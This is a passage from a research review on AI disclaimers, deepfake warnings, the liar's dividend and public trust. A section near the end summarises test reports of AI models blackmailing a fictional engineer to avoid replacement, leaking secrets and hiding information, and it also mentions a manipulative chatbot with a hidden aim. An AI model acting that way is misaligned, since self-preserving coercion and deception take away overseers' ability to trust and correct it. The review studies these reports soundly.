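
The cases were also designed to be ambiguous between two diagnoses, so a student who kept the original one had not made a mistake. Kıyak and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the students gave the AI's advice too little weight, because people in other advice experiments typically move about twice as far towards an adviser. Their more useful suggestion is that the students already thought so little of ChatGPT's credibility that a reminder could hardly lower it.

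Todkar's study cannot support the opposite claim in its subtitle, that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence". Its 52 participants gave 378 sets of ratings of short texts on finance, medicine and AI, but made no decisions. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, but Todkar did not compare people's trust with whether the texts deserved it. The question about how much the disclaimer had influenced them evidently did not work as intended, because people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average.

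### Telling people where a system fails

A more specific notice could help people choose which answers to doubt. Ventura and colleagues tested a disclosure of this kind, about rotated and blurred photographs, and it improved calibration on some measures. But participants never decided whether to act on a prediction, so the experiment provides no evidence about rejected advice. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also so highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that they may not have distinguished between the three.

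Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience of the system mattered more than what they had read about it. This result partly reflects how they measured calibration, which was mostly as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's performance on the images that person saw. Someone who rates every prediction at 70% will seem well calibrated with one set of images and badly calibrated with another, without noticing anything about the system's performance. For case-by-case trust, the set of images explained about 31% of the variation in this distance but only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. The introductions explained a further 5% of the variation in those ratings.

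*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* is a June 2026 review of 18 studies relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals or employers offer to the public. It ranks general warnings as having the weakest and most mixed effects, but that ranking rests on very few studies and fits poorly with the results of Bo and colleagues, whose plain disclaimer did better than two more elaborate interventions. According to the review, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail are more promising. In research on three different tasks, they helped people detect the system's errors and rely on it more appropriately.

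The review also describes an experiment in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims by AI. If that result holds more widely, a broad attack on AI's credibility could make people distrust AI in general without protecting them from its false claims.

Checking advice, like rejecting it, can be a sensible response to a warning. The review separates scepticism, the sense that an answer may need checking, from verification, the act of checking it. A user who doubts a right answer, looks it up and then follows it loses only a little time. Disclaimers usually tell users to check answers, but Bo and colleagues told participants not to consult other sources, so their experiment could not show whether the disclaimer led anyone to check. Links to sources make checking easier, and the review associates them with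 less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Lawyers' mistakes suggest that people who know AI can err do not always check its output. By mid-May 2026, a public database cited in the review listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations. We cannot tell from this count how often warnings fail, because nobody knows how many other lawyers heeded them and checked.

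### When people stop noticing the notice

People who see the same message repeatedly may stop noticing it, which is called habituation. Safety researchers use a related term, alarm fatigue, for the habit of ignoring warnings that usually prove unfounded. Bo and colleagues raise this problem and suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw the disclaimer at most four times. Nahar's participants saw theirs 18 times, but the published results average over all the answers, so they don't show whether the effect faded.

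Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness", meaning that people overlook notices at the top of a page. The evidence is that influence was rated 3.11 with a banner above texts about AI and 3.12 with no disclaimer. This 0.01-point difference, on a question that people answered even without a disclaimer, is no evidence of habituation. None of these experiments followed users for weeks, so it is unknown how quickly a chatbot disclaimer loses its effect. If people stop noticing the disclaimer, it also stops making them doubt correct answers.

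A notice can also fail with people who read it carefully, if they already know what it says. This may have been true of Kıyak's students and of the chatbot users in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly all of whom knew without a label that they were talking to an AI. Changing the colour or position of a notice might counter habituation, but it would not give these people new information.

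Showing the warning only when an error is likely could help with both problems. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A notice under every answer leaves the chance of error at 10% for each. Suppose instead that a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Of the 170 flagged answers, 80 (47%) are wrong, compared with 20 (2.4%) of the 830 unflagged ones. This gives the reader a reason to check the flagged answers and not the others. However, the 20 missed errors would look more trustworthy, as unlabelled fakes do on a platform that labels most AI-made content. With a poor detector, most flags would be false alarms and people would learn to ignore them too.

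### Disclosures that increase compliance

A disclosure can also push people towards the advice it was meant to make them question. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments on advisers with a conflict of interest, such as profiting from a particular choice. Disclosing the conflict could lower people's trust in the advice and still increase the pressure they felt to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict.

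In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) add a second reason. After a doctor discloses a financial interest, a patient who refuses the recommended treatment may seem to be accusing the doctor of bias. Both findings are reasons not to judge a disclosure by trust ratings, since trust can fall while compliance rises.

This pressure probably does not carry over to chatbots, because a user can ignore a chatbot's advice in private without insulting anyone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a campaign chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence rather than increasing compliance. The pressure might return if an assistant speaks on behalf of someone the user knows, such as their doctor.

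A different mechanism could apply more easily to chatbots. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought about what the disclosure meant. One of Todkar's participants similarly said an AI disclaimer gave them more confidence because the system seemed aware of its limits. That is a single comment, but an experiment could test the idea by giving people wrong advice with and without a modest-sounding disclaimer. Bo and colleagues' results on logic questions are some evidence against it, since people followed wrong advice less often when the disclaimer was present.

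### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People trusted the AI adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin wary and trust it more as it proved reliable. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, 83% of people adopted the adviser's answer when it disagreed with them in the first conversation. After four conversations with feedback, 90% followed an adviser that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. Feedback therefore seems to work mainly by lowering trust that an assistant has not earned.

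Outside the laboratory, feedback is rarely so prompt or clear. People who take a chatbot's advice about a diet or a career may wait months for a result, and then cannot tell how much the advice contributed. Some questions never get a settled answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a quiz tournament, where feedback does come quickly. In the tournament, 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems. A team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own, and one team did so immediately after its AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ.

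Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active, and together the eight gained 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had lost points for the team. Muted AIs still offered suggestions on questions that the team discussed. Players could stop relying on an AI's judgement about when to answer and still use its knowledge, which a general warning does not help anyone to do.

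Wrong answers on the discussed questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Every team saw results as it played, so the improvement may have come from practice with the format as well as feedback on the AIs. The players also treated agreement as feedback. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

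Training without such feedback may not be enough even for professionals. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult GPT-4o about fictitious patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

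Feedback offers the least protection against an assistant with a hidden aim. The assistant's accurate answers on other topics would build the same kind of track record that led 67% of Jones's students to abandon a correct answer. Spot checks on easy questions would only add to that record, so useful checks would have to include the topics on which someone stands to gain from a wrong answer.

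## False claims that real recordings are AI fakes

Widespread doubt about recordings can help people who have something to hide. In a 2019 article on deepfakes, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. Once the public learns that software can fake a convincing recording, someone caught doing wrong in a genuine recording can call it a fake. Some listeners can't tell who is right, so they give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

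Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, attribute to Chesney and Citron the view that the "liar's dividend", the benefit liars get from dismissing real recordings as fake, grows with public awareness of deepfakes. Public warnings raise that awareness, so if this view is right, even an accurate warning makes false denials a little more believable.

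### Why a warning might make a denial more believable

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem of probability, in which a denial is more credible when people believe fakes are more common. Suppose a voter thinks that 5% of scandalous clips are fake. The voter also assumes that every politician shown in a fake clip denies it, and that half of those shown in real clips do too. After hearing a denial, the voter should put the chance of a fake at about 10%. If a warning had first raised the voter's estimate from 5% to 20%, the same denial would raise it to 33%. The denial adds about 5 percentage points of doubt without the warning and 13 with it.

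The tactic could also become less effective with overuse. If every guilty politician called real recordings deepfakes, voters would learn nothing from a denial and would be no more doubtful than before they heard it.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that claiming a recording is fake can have procedural value for an accused person even if the judges finally reject the claim. It gives the example of a commander before the International Criminal Court who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that the audio was cloned. The claim presumably helps him because the prosecution has to spend time proving that the file is authentic.

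### Crying "fake" after a real scandal

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experiments on whether the tactic works. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults real scandals in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about the remark, but 3,467 watched a video of it that lasted about ten seconds.

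Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, the replies raised support compared with silence in the two experiments that used both text and video.

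| | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, reply stressing uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text, reply blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video, reply stressing uncertainty | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video, reply blaming opponents | Not significant | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. The share was 32–34% among those who saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation. The claims worked on independents and even on members of the opposing party, whom Schiff and colleagues had expected to resist them.

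The tactic was much weaker against video, perhaps because people find it harder to dismiss what they have seen. But the replies also differed. Readers of the text were told only that the story was untrue, whereas viewers had to accept that somebody had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake. So the results don't show how much of the gap is due to video itself.

It is also unclear whether people believed the denials. Most of the experiments found no significant change in belief in the scandal, but they asked only whether "the story" was true, which people could have taken to mean the politician's version. The last experiment asked 2,838 people whether the politician had really said the offensive words. 44% of those who saw no reply believed the politician had, compared with 35–36% of those who read a claim of misinformation. Some people may also have rewarded the politician for fighting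 back, whether or not they believed the denial.

People who saw a claim of misinformation did not trust the media detectably less than people who saw no reply. Trust was already low, with only 23–33% of the no-reply group saying they trusted the media.

### An ordinary denial works almost as well

A politician can deny a story without mentioning fake news or AI. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues tested three replies to a written report of a scandal on 2,996 people: a claim of misinformation that stressed uncertainty, a plain denial and an apology. Support for the politician was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim of misinformation than after the apology. It was only 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, and that difference was not statistically significant (p = .167). Its rough confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.15.

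This result weakens the case against public warnings. A plain denial doesn't depend on anyone having heard of deepfakes, and politicians were using plain denials long before deepfakes existed. If a plain denial works about as well, most of the measured benefit may come simply from denying the scandal. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that awareness of misinformation may also have made plain denials more believable. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because all its participants lived in the same country at the same time.

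The clearest gains also involved written stories, which anyone could invent without AI. A warning about deepfakes should matter most for video, but the reply stressing uncertainty failed for video in both experiments. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the second. If awareness alone made denials credible, this reply should have started to work. Instead, the reply blaming opponents started to work for video. Schiff and colleagues suggest greater awareness as one possible reason, but the second experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and used a different survey company to recruit participants.

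### A deepfake claim against an apology

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) of the University of Würzburg doubted that real video still holds up so well against claims that it is fake. They point out that about half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers, and that people tend to find familiar information more believable. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

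The deepfake claim raised ratings of the politician's leadership by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of how likely the video was to be technically manipulated by 0.94 points. Even after an apology, viewers were unsure whether the video was genuine, with an average rating of about 3.7, where 4 meant "undecided".

Grohmann and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a liar's dividend for video, but comparing the false claim with an apology makes the dividend look larger. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work confirms an accusation that the clip alone doesn't prove, so the gap between the two groups includes the damage done by confessing as well as any benefit from lying. In their own analysis, the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings. The American video experiments compared the false claim with silence,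 so their results don't contradict these.

The choice of scandal may also have helped the liar. Slowing a recording can make a sober speaker sound drunk, so manipulation was an unusually plausible excuse.

The German study found no direct loss of trust in the media (p = .470), but it had so few participants that this is only weak evidence of no effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, trust could have dropped by almost 0.4 points on a five-point scale. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but distrust of the media could just as easily have made them suspect the video.

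These are the most recent experimental data on the tactic, and they predate video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. A deepfake claim may be more believable now that almost anyone can make a realistic clip. Viewers may also have heard the excuse more often, and Grohmann and colleagues leave open whether repeated claims become more effective or eventually backfire.

### A false fact-check of a real speech

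The accusation can also come from someone other than the person in the recording. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine, little-known video of the European politician Frans Timmermans presenting the EU's Green Deal on climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that either called claims in the video inaccurate or called the video a deepfake that the climate lobby had made to hide the truth.

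Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, but both lowered the video's credibility by about the same amount. An accusation can therefore do harm even when people doubt it. Neither accusation affected support for the Green Deal. The video lost the most credibility among people who considered climate change urgent, which counts against the idea that people mainly used the label as an excuse to reject unwelcome information.

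Three days later, people who had read either fact-check still rated the video as less credible than people who had read none did. Some of this apparent lasting effect may be a chance difference between groups. Hameleers and Marquart had three groups that saw no fact-check on the first day, but two of them received one on the third, which left only one for comparison. On the first day, that group had rated the video significantly higher than another group that had seen exactly the same material.

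The experiment is also only indirect evidence for the liar's dividend. Readers usually have more reason to believe a fact-checker than a politician defending his own reputation, and the person in the experiment's video lost credibility instead of escaping blame.

### Viewers who call real footage fake

Outside experiments, people often call real footage fake without prompting from the person it shows. Twomey and colleagues analysed 1,231 English, German and French posts about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. They counted 60 cases in which users called real media a deepfake and only 11 in which users correctly identified one. Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which a fault made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as proof that he was ill or in hiding. In 85 cases, fear of deepfakes had undermined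 users' trust in footage of the war, and some of these users trusted none of it.

The ratio of 60 to 11 doesn't measure how well people judge video. The war produced far more real footage than deepfakes, so users had many more chances to wrongly call something fake. The researchers also searched only for posts containing the word "deepfake", which left out everyone who simply believed a real video.

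Twomey and colleagues conclude that raising awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in genuine videos. The posts they studied are consistent with this, but they did not compare people who had seen warnings with people who had not. Some of the posts also suggest that a warning helped. Ukraine's government had warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering. When a crude one appeared in March 2022, people in 36 posts treated deepfakes in the war as something they had expected.

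A similar mistake reached a much larger audience in March 2026. On 12 March, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press briefing since the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. Social media users shared a frame in which his hand appeared to have six fingers, and claimed that he was dead and the footage AI-generated. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?*, for the news agency AFP, that one such post received nearly five million views. The clip was real. The fact-checking site BOOM explains that the apparent extra finger was the bulge of the palm below the little finger. It also reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence.

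The FBI tells people to look for distorted hands, among other signs of a fake. The users who counted Netanyahu's fingers applied that kind of cue to a blurry frame of genuine video, and he gained nothing from the resulting doubt. Even a specific warning can cause false alarms in this way, although nobody knows how many of these users learned the cue from a warning.

A 2025 case is closer to what Chesney and Citron described, because the person who denied the video was real had an interest in the matter. The video showed someone throwing a black bag out of an upstairs White House window. A White House official told Time that a contractor had been doing "regular maintenance" (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated" because the windows do not open.

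At the same event, Trump remarked, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI", which Smith (2025) calls telling. Bussey's longer quotation for Fox News makes the remark more ambiguous, because Trump said that he might have to blame AI himself, but also that he sees "so many phony things". He may have sincerely thought the video was fake. He had little to gain from lying about it, since his staff had already explained it and it showed nothing scandalous. The case shows how easily a public figure can now call a real video an AI fake, but it doesn't show that people believe the claim.

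### Do warnings increase the dividend?

The argument against warnings combines two findings from separate experiments. Ternovski and colleagues found that a general warning can make people more likely to call a genuine clip fake, and other experiments found that a false denial can win a politician support. But Ternovski's participants heard no denial, and the experiments on denials did not vary whether people had read a warning beforehand, so none of these studies shows that a denial works better after a warning. Grohmann and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether people who are already sceptical respond differently to a deepfake claim.

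The two effects might add up, so that a liar gains the same amount with or without a warning. They might reinforce each other, as in the voter's calculation. A warning could even make denials less effective if it told people that guilty politicians sometimes dismiss real recordings as deepfakes.

An experiment could test this by showing the same genuine clip to four equal groups. One group would read a warning before the clip, one would read a denial after it, one would read both, and one would read neither. If the denial raised support by 0.2 standard deviations without the warning and 0.4 with it, researchers would need about 3,100 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the warning increased the gain only to 0.3, they would need about 12,500. A null result from a few hundred people would therefore be weak evidence that warnings don't make denials more effective.

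The experiment should also include a deepfake of the politician. A warning that makes denials more believable helps people who truthfully deny a fake as well as people who falsely deny a real recording. The harm to accountability depends on which kind of denial the public hears more often, and on whether the warning helps people tell them apart.

### Evidence that can defeat a false denial

Independent confirmation gives listeners better evidence than the politician's word. In one of Schiff's experiments, a fact-check that rejected the false claim removed the politician's gain in support. That gain was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely statistically significant, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

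Cameras can also add a digital signature that a forger cannot copy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates that the liar's dividend on a signed recording is zero. But once most genuine recordings carry a signature, people will have more reason to doubt those that don't. A bystander's genuine video of a crime, filmed on an old phone, would then be easier to deny than it is today.

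## Reports that AI models deceive, and belief in accurate safety information

People can doubt AI systems as well as recordings. AI developers and outside testers sometimes publish evidence that a model lied or schemed during a test, and the news reaches many people who use similar models every day. These reports may make them more careful, but could also make them reject accurate safety information.

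Some accurate safety information comes from AI, such as a chatbot's correct advice about a vaccine, a flood or a polling station. Other information is about AI, such as a test report, an incident notice or an official warning. News of a deceptive model could affect trust in the two kinds differently. An alarmed reader might ignore a chatbot's sound medical advice but pay more attention to the next warning about AI, while a reader who dismisses the news as hype might keep trusting the chatbot and ignore the warning.

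### What developers reported

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. Anthropic also disclosed that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived so readily. The next month, Anthropic reported that models from several developers had used blackmail and leaked secrets. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that leading models from several companies sometimes hid or distorted relevant information in tests.

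Critics objected that the test settings were contrived. Anthropic called its scenarios artificial and said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. Defenders reply that such tests, like crash tests, are meant to find failures before they do harm. Either way, an artificial test can show that a model is able to deceive, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

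How much readers should change their minds therefore depends on the task. In Lee and See's terms, trust should be specific. If a model schemed in a test to avoid being replaced, a company has good reason not to let it run the email system unsupervised, but that is a much weaker reason to doubt its advice on treating a burn.

None of the experiments described here had people read a report that AI models deceive and then measured their trust in AI, developers, regulators or later warnings, so the evidence is indirect. The closest is the DISARM experiment, in which Smith and colleagues found that general trust in AI fell. But their participants had just dealt with a manipulative agent themselves, which is more personal than reading about somebody else's test.

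The timing of the discovery also seemed to matter. Even after everyone had learned the agent's hidden aim, people who had seen DISARM's warnings during the chat rated the agent's advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than people who found out only afterwards.

### Trust in AI and the effect of its corrections

In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it using facts. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If news of deceptive models makes people distrust AI, corrections like these might stop working.

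Orchinik and Rand cite this study and Lin and colleagues (2025) as evidence that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by talking to it. In Lin's American experiment, chatbots argued about the 2024 presidential candidates. PsyPost reports that about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points out of 100. Distrust of AI may therefore protect people from chatbot campaigning, but it may also keep them from benefiting from corrections.

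Both findings about trust are correlations. People who distrust AI may also distrust scientists or hold their beliefs more firmly, and either could explain why a chatbot persuades them less. Increasing their trust in AI would not necessarily make the chatbot more persuasive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which warnings of political bias made ChatGPT's accurate corrections less effective, is better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned the warnings at random. The strongest warning described political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only factual information and authentic photographs. Even so, among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34.4% gave it up without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning.

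The warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, less than half its effect on the misconception (0.22). A study that measured only trust would have missed most of the harm. This is a reason for caution about Orchinik and Rand's finding that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI. Their results do not rule out a fall of about 0.10 standard deviations, which would be roughly 2 to 2.5 points on their 100-point scale if answers varied as much as such ratings usually do.

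People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the comparison group, so they had not simply stopped listening. They were also less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations). This could matter more over time, because people who avoid these conversations won't see the corrections.

A report of deception might have a weaker effect than these warnings because, like the even-handed caution in the same experiment, it doesn't tell readers that the model opposes their party. But a report that a model lied to its testers casts doubt on its honesty on every subject, which an accusation of political bias does not.

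### The same arguments from an AI and from a person

Researchers can also test for distrust by giving people the same arguments and changing only their apparent source. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. A chatbot wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person, such as a trainee social worker.

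The AI label made the debate less persuasive, although Ballot and colleagues had expected it to help because people might feel less judged by a machine. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points out of 100 with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human one, relative to people who had no such debate. Participants also saw the supposed AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

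The human label's advantage may be smaller than the measured 5.9 points, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and such people may also be less likely to believe what they are told. The researchers found no difference in initial belief, age or education between these people and those who stayed in, but they could not check how much the debate would have changed the beliefs of equally suspicious people with the AI label. If the 87 had changed their minds no more than the comparison group did, the advantage would shrink to about 1.4 points, by a rough calculation.

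In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of 955 people that they were talking to an AI and the rest that they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, with no difference between the two groups. About a fifth of those told they were talking to an expert suspected it was an AI, but leaving them out did not change the result.

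Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons their result differs. Health may matter more to people than the topics in the earlier study, or people may have become warier of AI through disappointing experiences, negative news and greater awareness of manipulative chatbots. The second explanation would support the worry about deception reports, but neither experiment measured what news people had read. The two studies also differed in topics, participants and rules for excluding people, so comparing them cannot show that news coverage caused the difference.

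Other evidence on health advice also points to a small negative effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which people rated health-prevention messages slightly lower when told that AI had written them. In Ballot's experiment, though, debating an AI still reduced false beliefs when people knew it was an AI, so people can learn from a chatbot even if they are wary of it.

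### Election information written by AI

AI can also write accurate information for officials to publish. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written rebuttals of election rumours on 4,293 American registered voters. In August 2024, about half the participants read an AI-written article rebutting a false rumour, such as that hackers had broken into voting technology. The others read an AI-written article about remote work. Every participant then read a news article promoting the rumour. The table shows average answers before and after reading, on a scale from 0 to 10.

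| | Rebuttal first | Unrelated article first |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour | 4.85 to 4.78 | 4.89 to 5.32 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | 6.69 to 6.52 | 6.62 to 6.25 |

The rebuttal kept belief in the rumour from rising. Confidence in the election fell in both groups, but less in the group given the rebuttal. A week later, the effect on belief in the rumour was smaller but still significant, while the effect on confidence was not significant. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* gives the impression that both effects lasted.

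In a second experiment, run in the last days before the election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*) assigned most of 5,432 voters to talk with a chatbot and the rest to read an article. Rebuttals of election rumours lowered belief in them by 0.32 points and raised confidence in the national count by 0.16, compared with AI-written material on other subjects. Of those assigned to a chatbot, 31% sent fewer than three messages, so the effect on people who fully took part may have been larger.

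After the election, belief in the rumours was still 0.20 points lower, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant. Donald Trump had won, and Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to Democrats', six times the effect of the rebuttals. Much of this trust evidently depended on who won rather than on how well officials counted the votes.

These experiments provide little evidence about distrust of AI, because neither varied what people were told about who wrote the material. The rebuttal of claims about voter fraud, as printed in the first paper, does not mention AI, so many readers may have assumed that a person wrote it. People who used the chatbot probably knew it was AI, as nearly everyone did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, even without a label. The chatbot still reduced belief in rumours, which suggests that knowing AI was involved did not eliminate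 the effect. Nobody tested whether the effect would persist if people heard that such models deceive.

The same rebuttal shows why some caution about accurate-looking AI text is sensible. It reports that a recount of 2.1 million ballots in Maricopa County, Arizona, changed the candidates' totals by 99 and 261 votes, and calls this 0.0017% of the votes. The correct figure is about 0.017%, ten times as large. Both percentages are tiny, so the mistake does not affect the conclusion, and a reader could reasonably have trusted the main point while checking the arithmetic. The error remained even though the researchers had revised the article until their human reviewers were satisfied.

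The rebuttals in the second experiment also lowered belief in election rumours they did not address, by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to misinformation, but it might also mean that people became more willing to reject any claim of a problem with an election. In the first experiment, people did become more confident in true facts about elections, but researchers would need to include a true but unwelcome report, such as one of a real counting error, to tell the two explanations apart.

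Officials may not need to warn about manipulation at all. Linegar's articles open with a warning that politically motivated actors spread false information. In another experiment, described in Scientific American, 19.5% of the comparison group believed false statements about elections, compared with 12.3% of people who read a forewarning and an explanation of election security, and 10.6% of those who read only the explanation. The last two figures are too close to show that the forewarning did harm, but it had no visible benefit. Accurate facts about how officials protect elections seem to account for most of the reduction in false beliefs.

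### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

If people hear repeatedly that AI models are dangerous but see no harm, they may also come to doubt the warnings and stop paying attention. Weather forecasters have long worried about this "cry wolf" effect, because about three in four tornado warnings in the United States are not followed by a tornado. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio. It differs from the false-alarm rate in the worked example about news, which is the share of true items that people call false.

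In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, after allowing for other factors. This is consistent with people learning to ignore warnings, but the study did not observe who took shelter, and some unmeasured difference between the areas could also have contributed.

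In a large regional survey, Ripberger and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. These errors included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so forecasters cannot protect the public's trust simply by issuing fewer warnings.

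Other research contradicts the idea that false alarms make people complacent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Most thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual share of warnings in their county that were false alarms. That share also did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to protect themselves, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously also notice when nothing happens.

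None of these three studies could randomly assign people to receive more false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn did so in the laboratory for *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), where participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. Many false alarms made participants less likely to follow the advice, but slightly reducing the number had no clear benefit. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more, as they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

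### What carries over to warnings about AI

The finding about probabilities should carry over fairly well. The headline "AI models deceive" gives readers no idea how likely they are to be deceived. A developer could report how often the behaviour occurred, in which version and under what conditions, and whether anyone has seen it outside a test. Readers could then take the finding seriously without expecting every chatbot to lie. The warning would also be less likely to look like a false alarm if nothing happened afterwards.

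Ripberger's result on missed tornadoes suggests that failing to warn people can also reduce trust. A developer that hid test results showing a model was deceptive, to avoid alarming people, would risk a much greater loss of trust if the model later harmed someone and the results came out. Developers and public agencies therefore can't assume that publishing fewer findings would keep trust high.

The comparison with tornado warnings fails mainly because reports of AI deception are harder to check afterward. A tornado warning covers a particular area and usually expires within an hour, after which everyone can see whether a tornado came. A report that models can deceive has no such deadline. If no harm follows, the danger may have been exaggerated, the developer may have fixed the model because of the test, or the deception may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Companies replace their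 models so often that the tested version may be out of use before anybody could find out.

People therefore cannot track how often these reports prove right, as they might with tornado warnings, and their trust is likely to depend more on what they already think of the source. A report that a model deceived its testers also describes something that already happened, so it remains true even if no user is ever harmed. But a reader who remembers only an alarming headline may later count it as a false alarm.

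The National Weather Service also has no product to sell, whereas an AI developer that publishes a frightening test result is describing its own product or a competitor's. Some readers may see this as honesty, and others as a boast about how powerful the model is. The Weather Service asks people to do one clear thing, which is to take shelter. A report on an AI test often gives ordinary users nothing to do, so even those who believe it may not behave differently.

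Some warnings about AI are much more like tornado warnings, because they contain a specific claim that someone can check. The FBI warned of videos promoting a copy of a particular website, and investigators can confirm that the copy exists. ECRI described a chatbot approving an unsafe electrode placement, and a hospital can ask the chatbot the same question. An organisation that regularly publishes such warnings builds a record of being right or wrong, and the public can adjust its trust accordingly.
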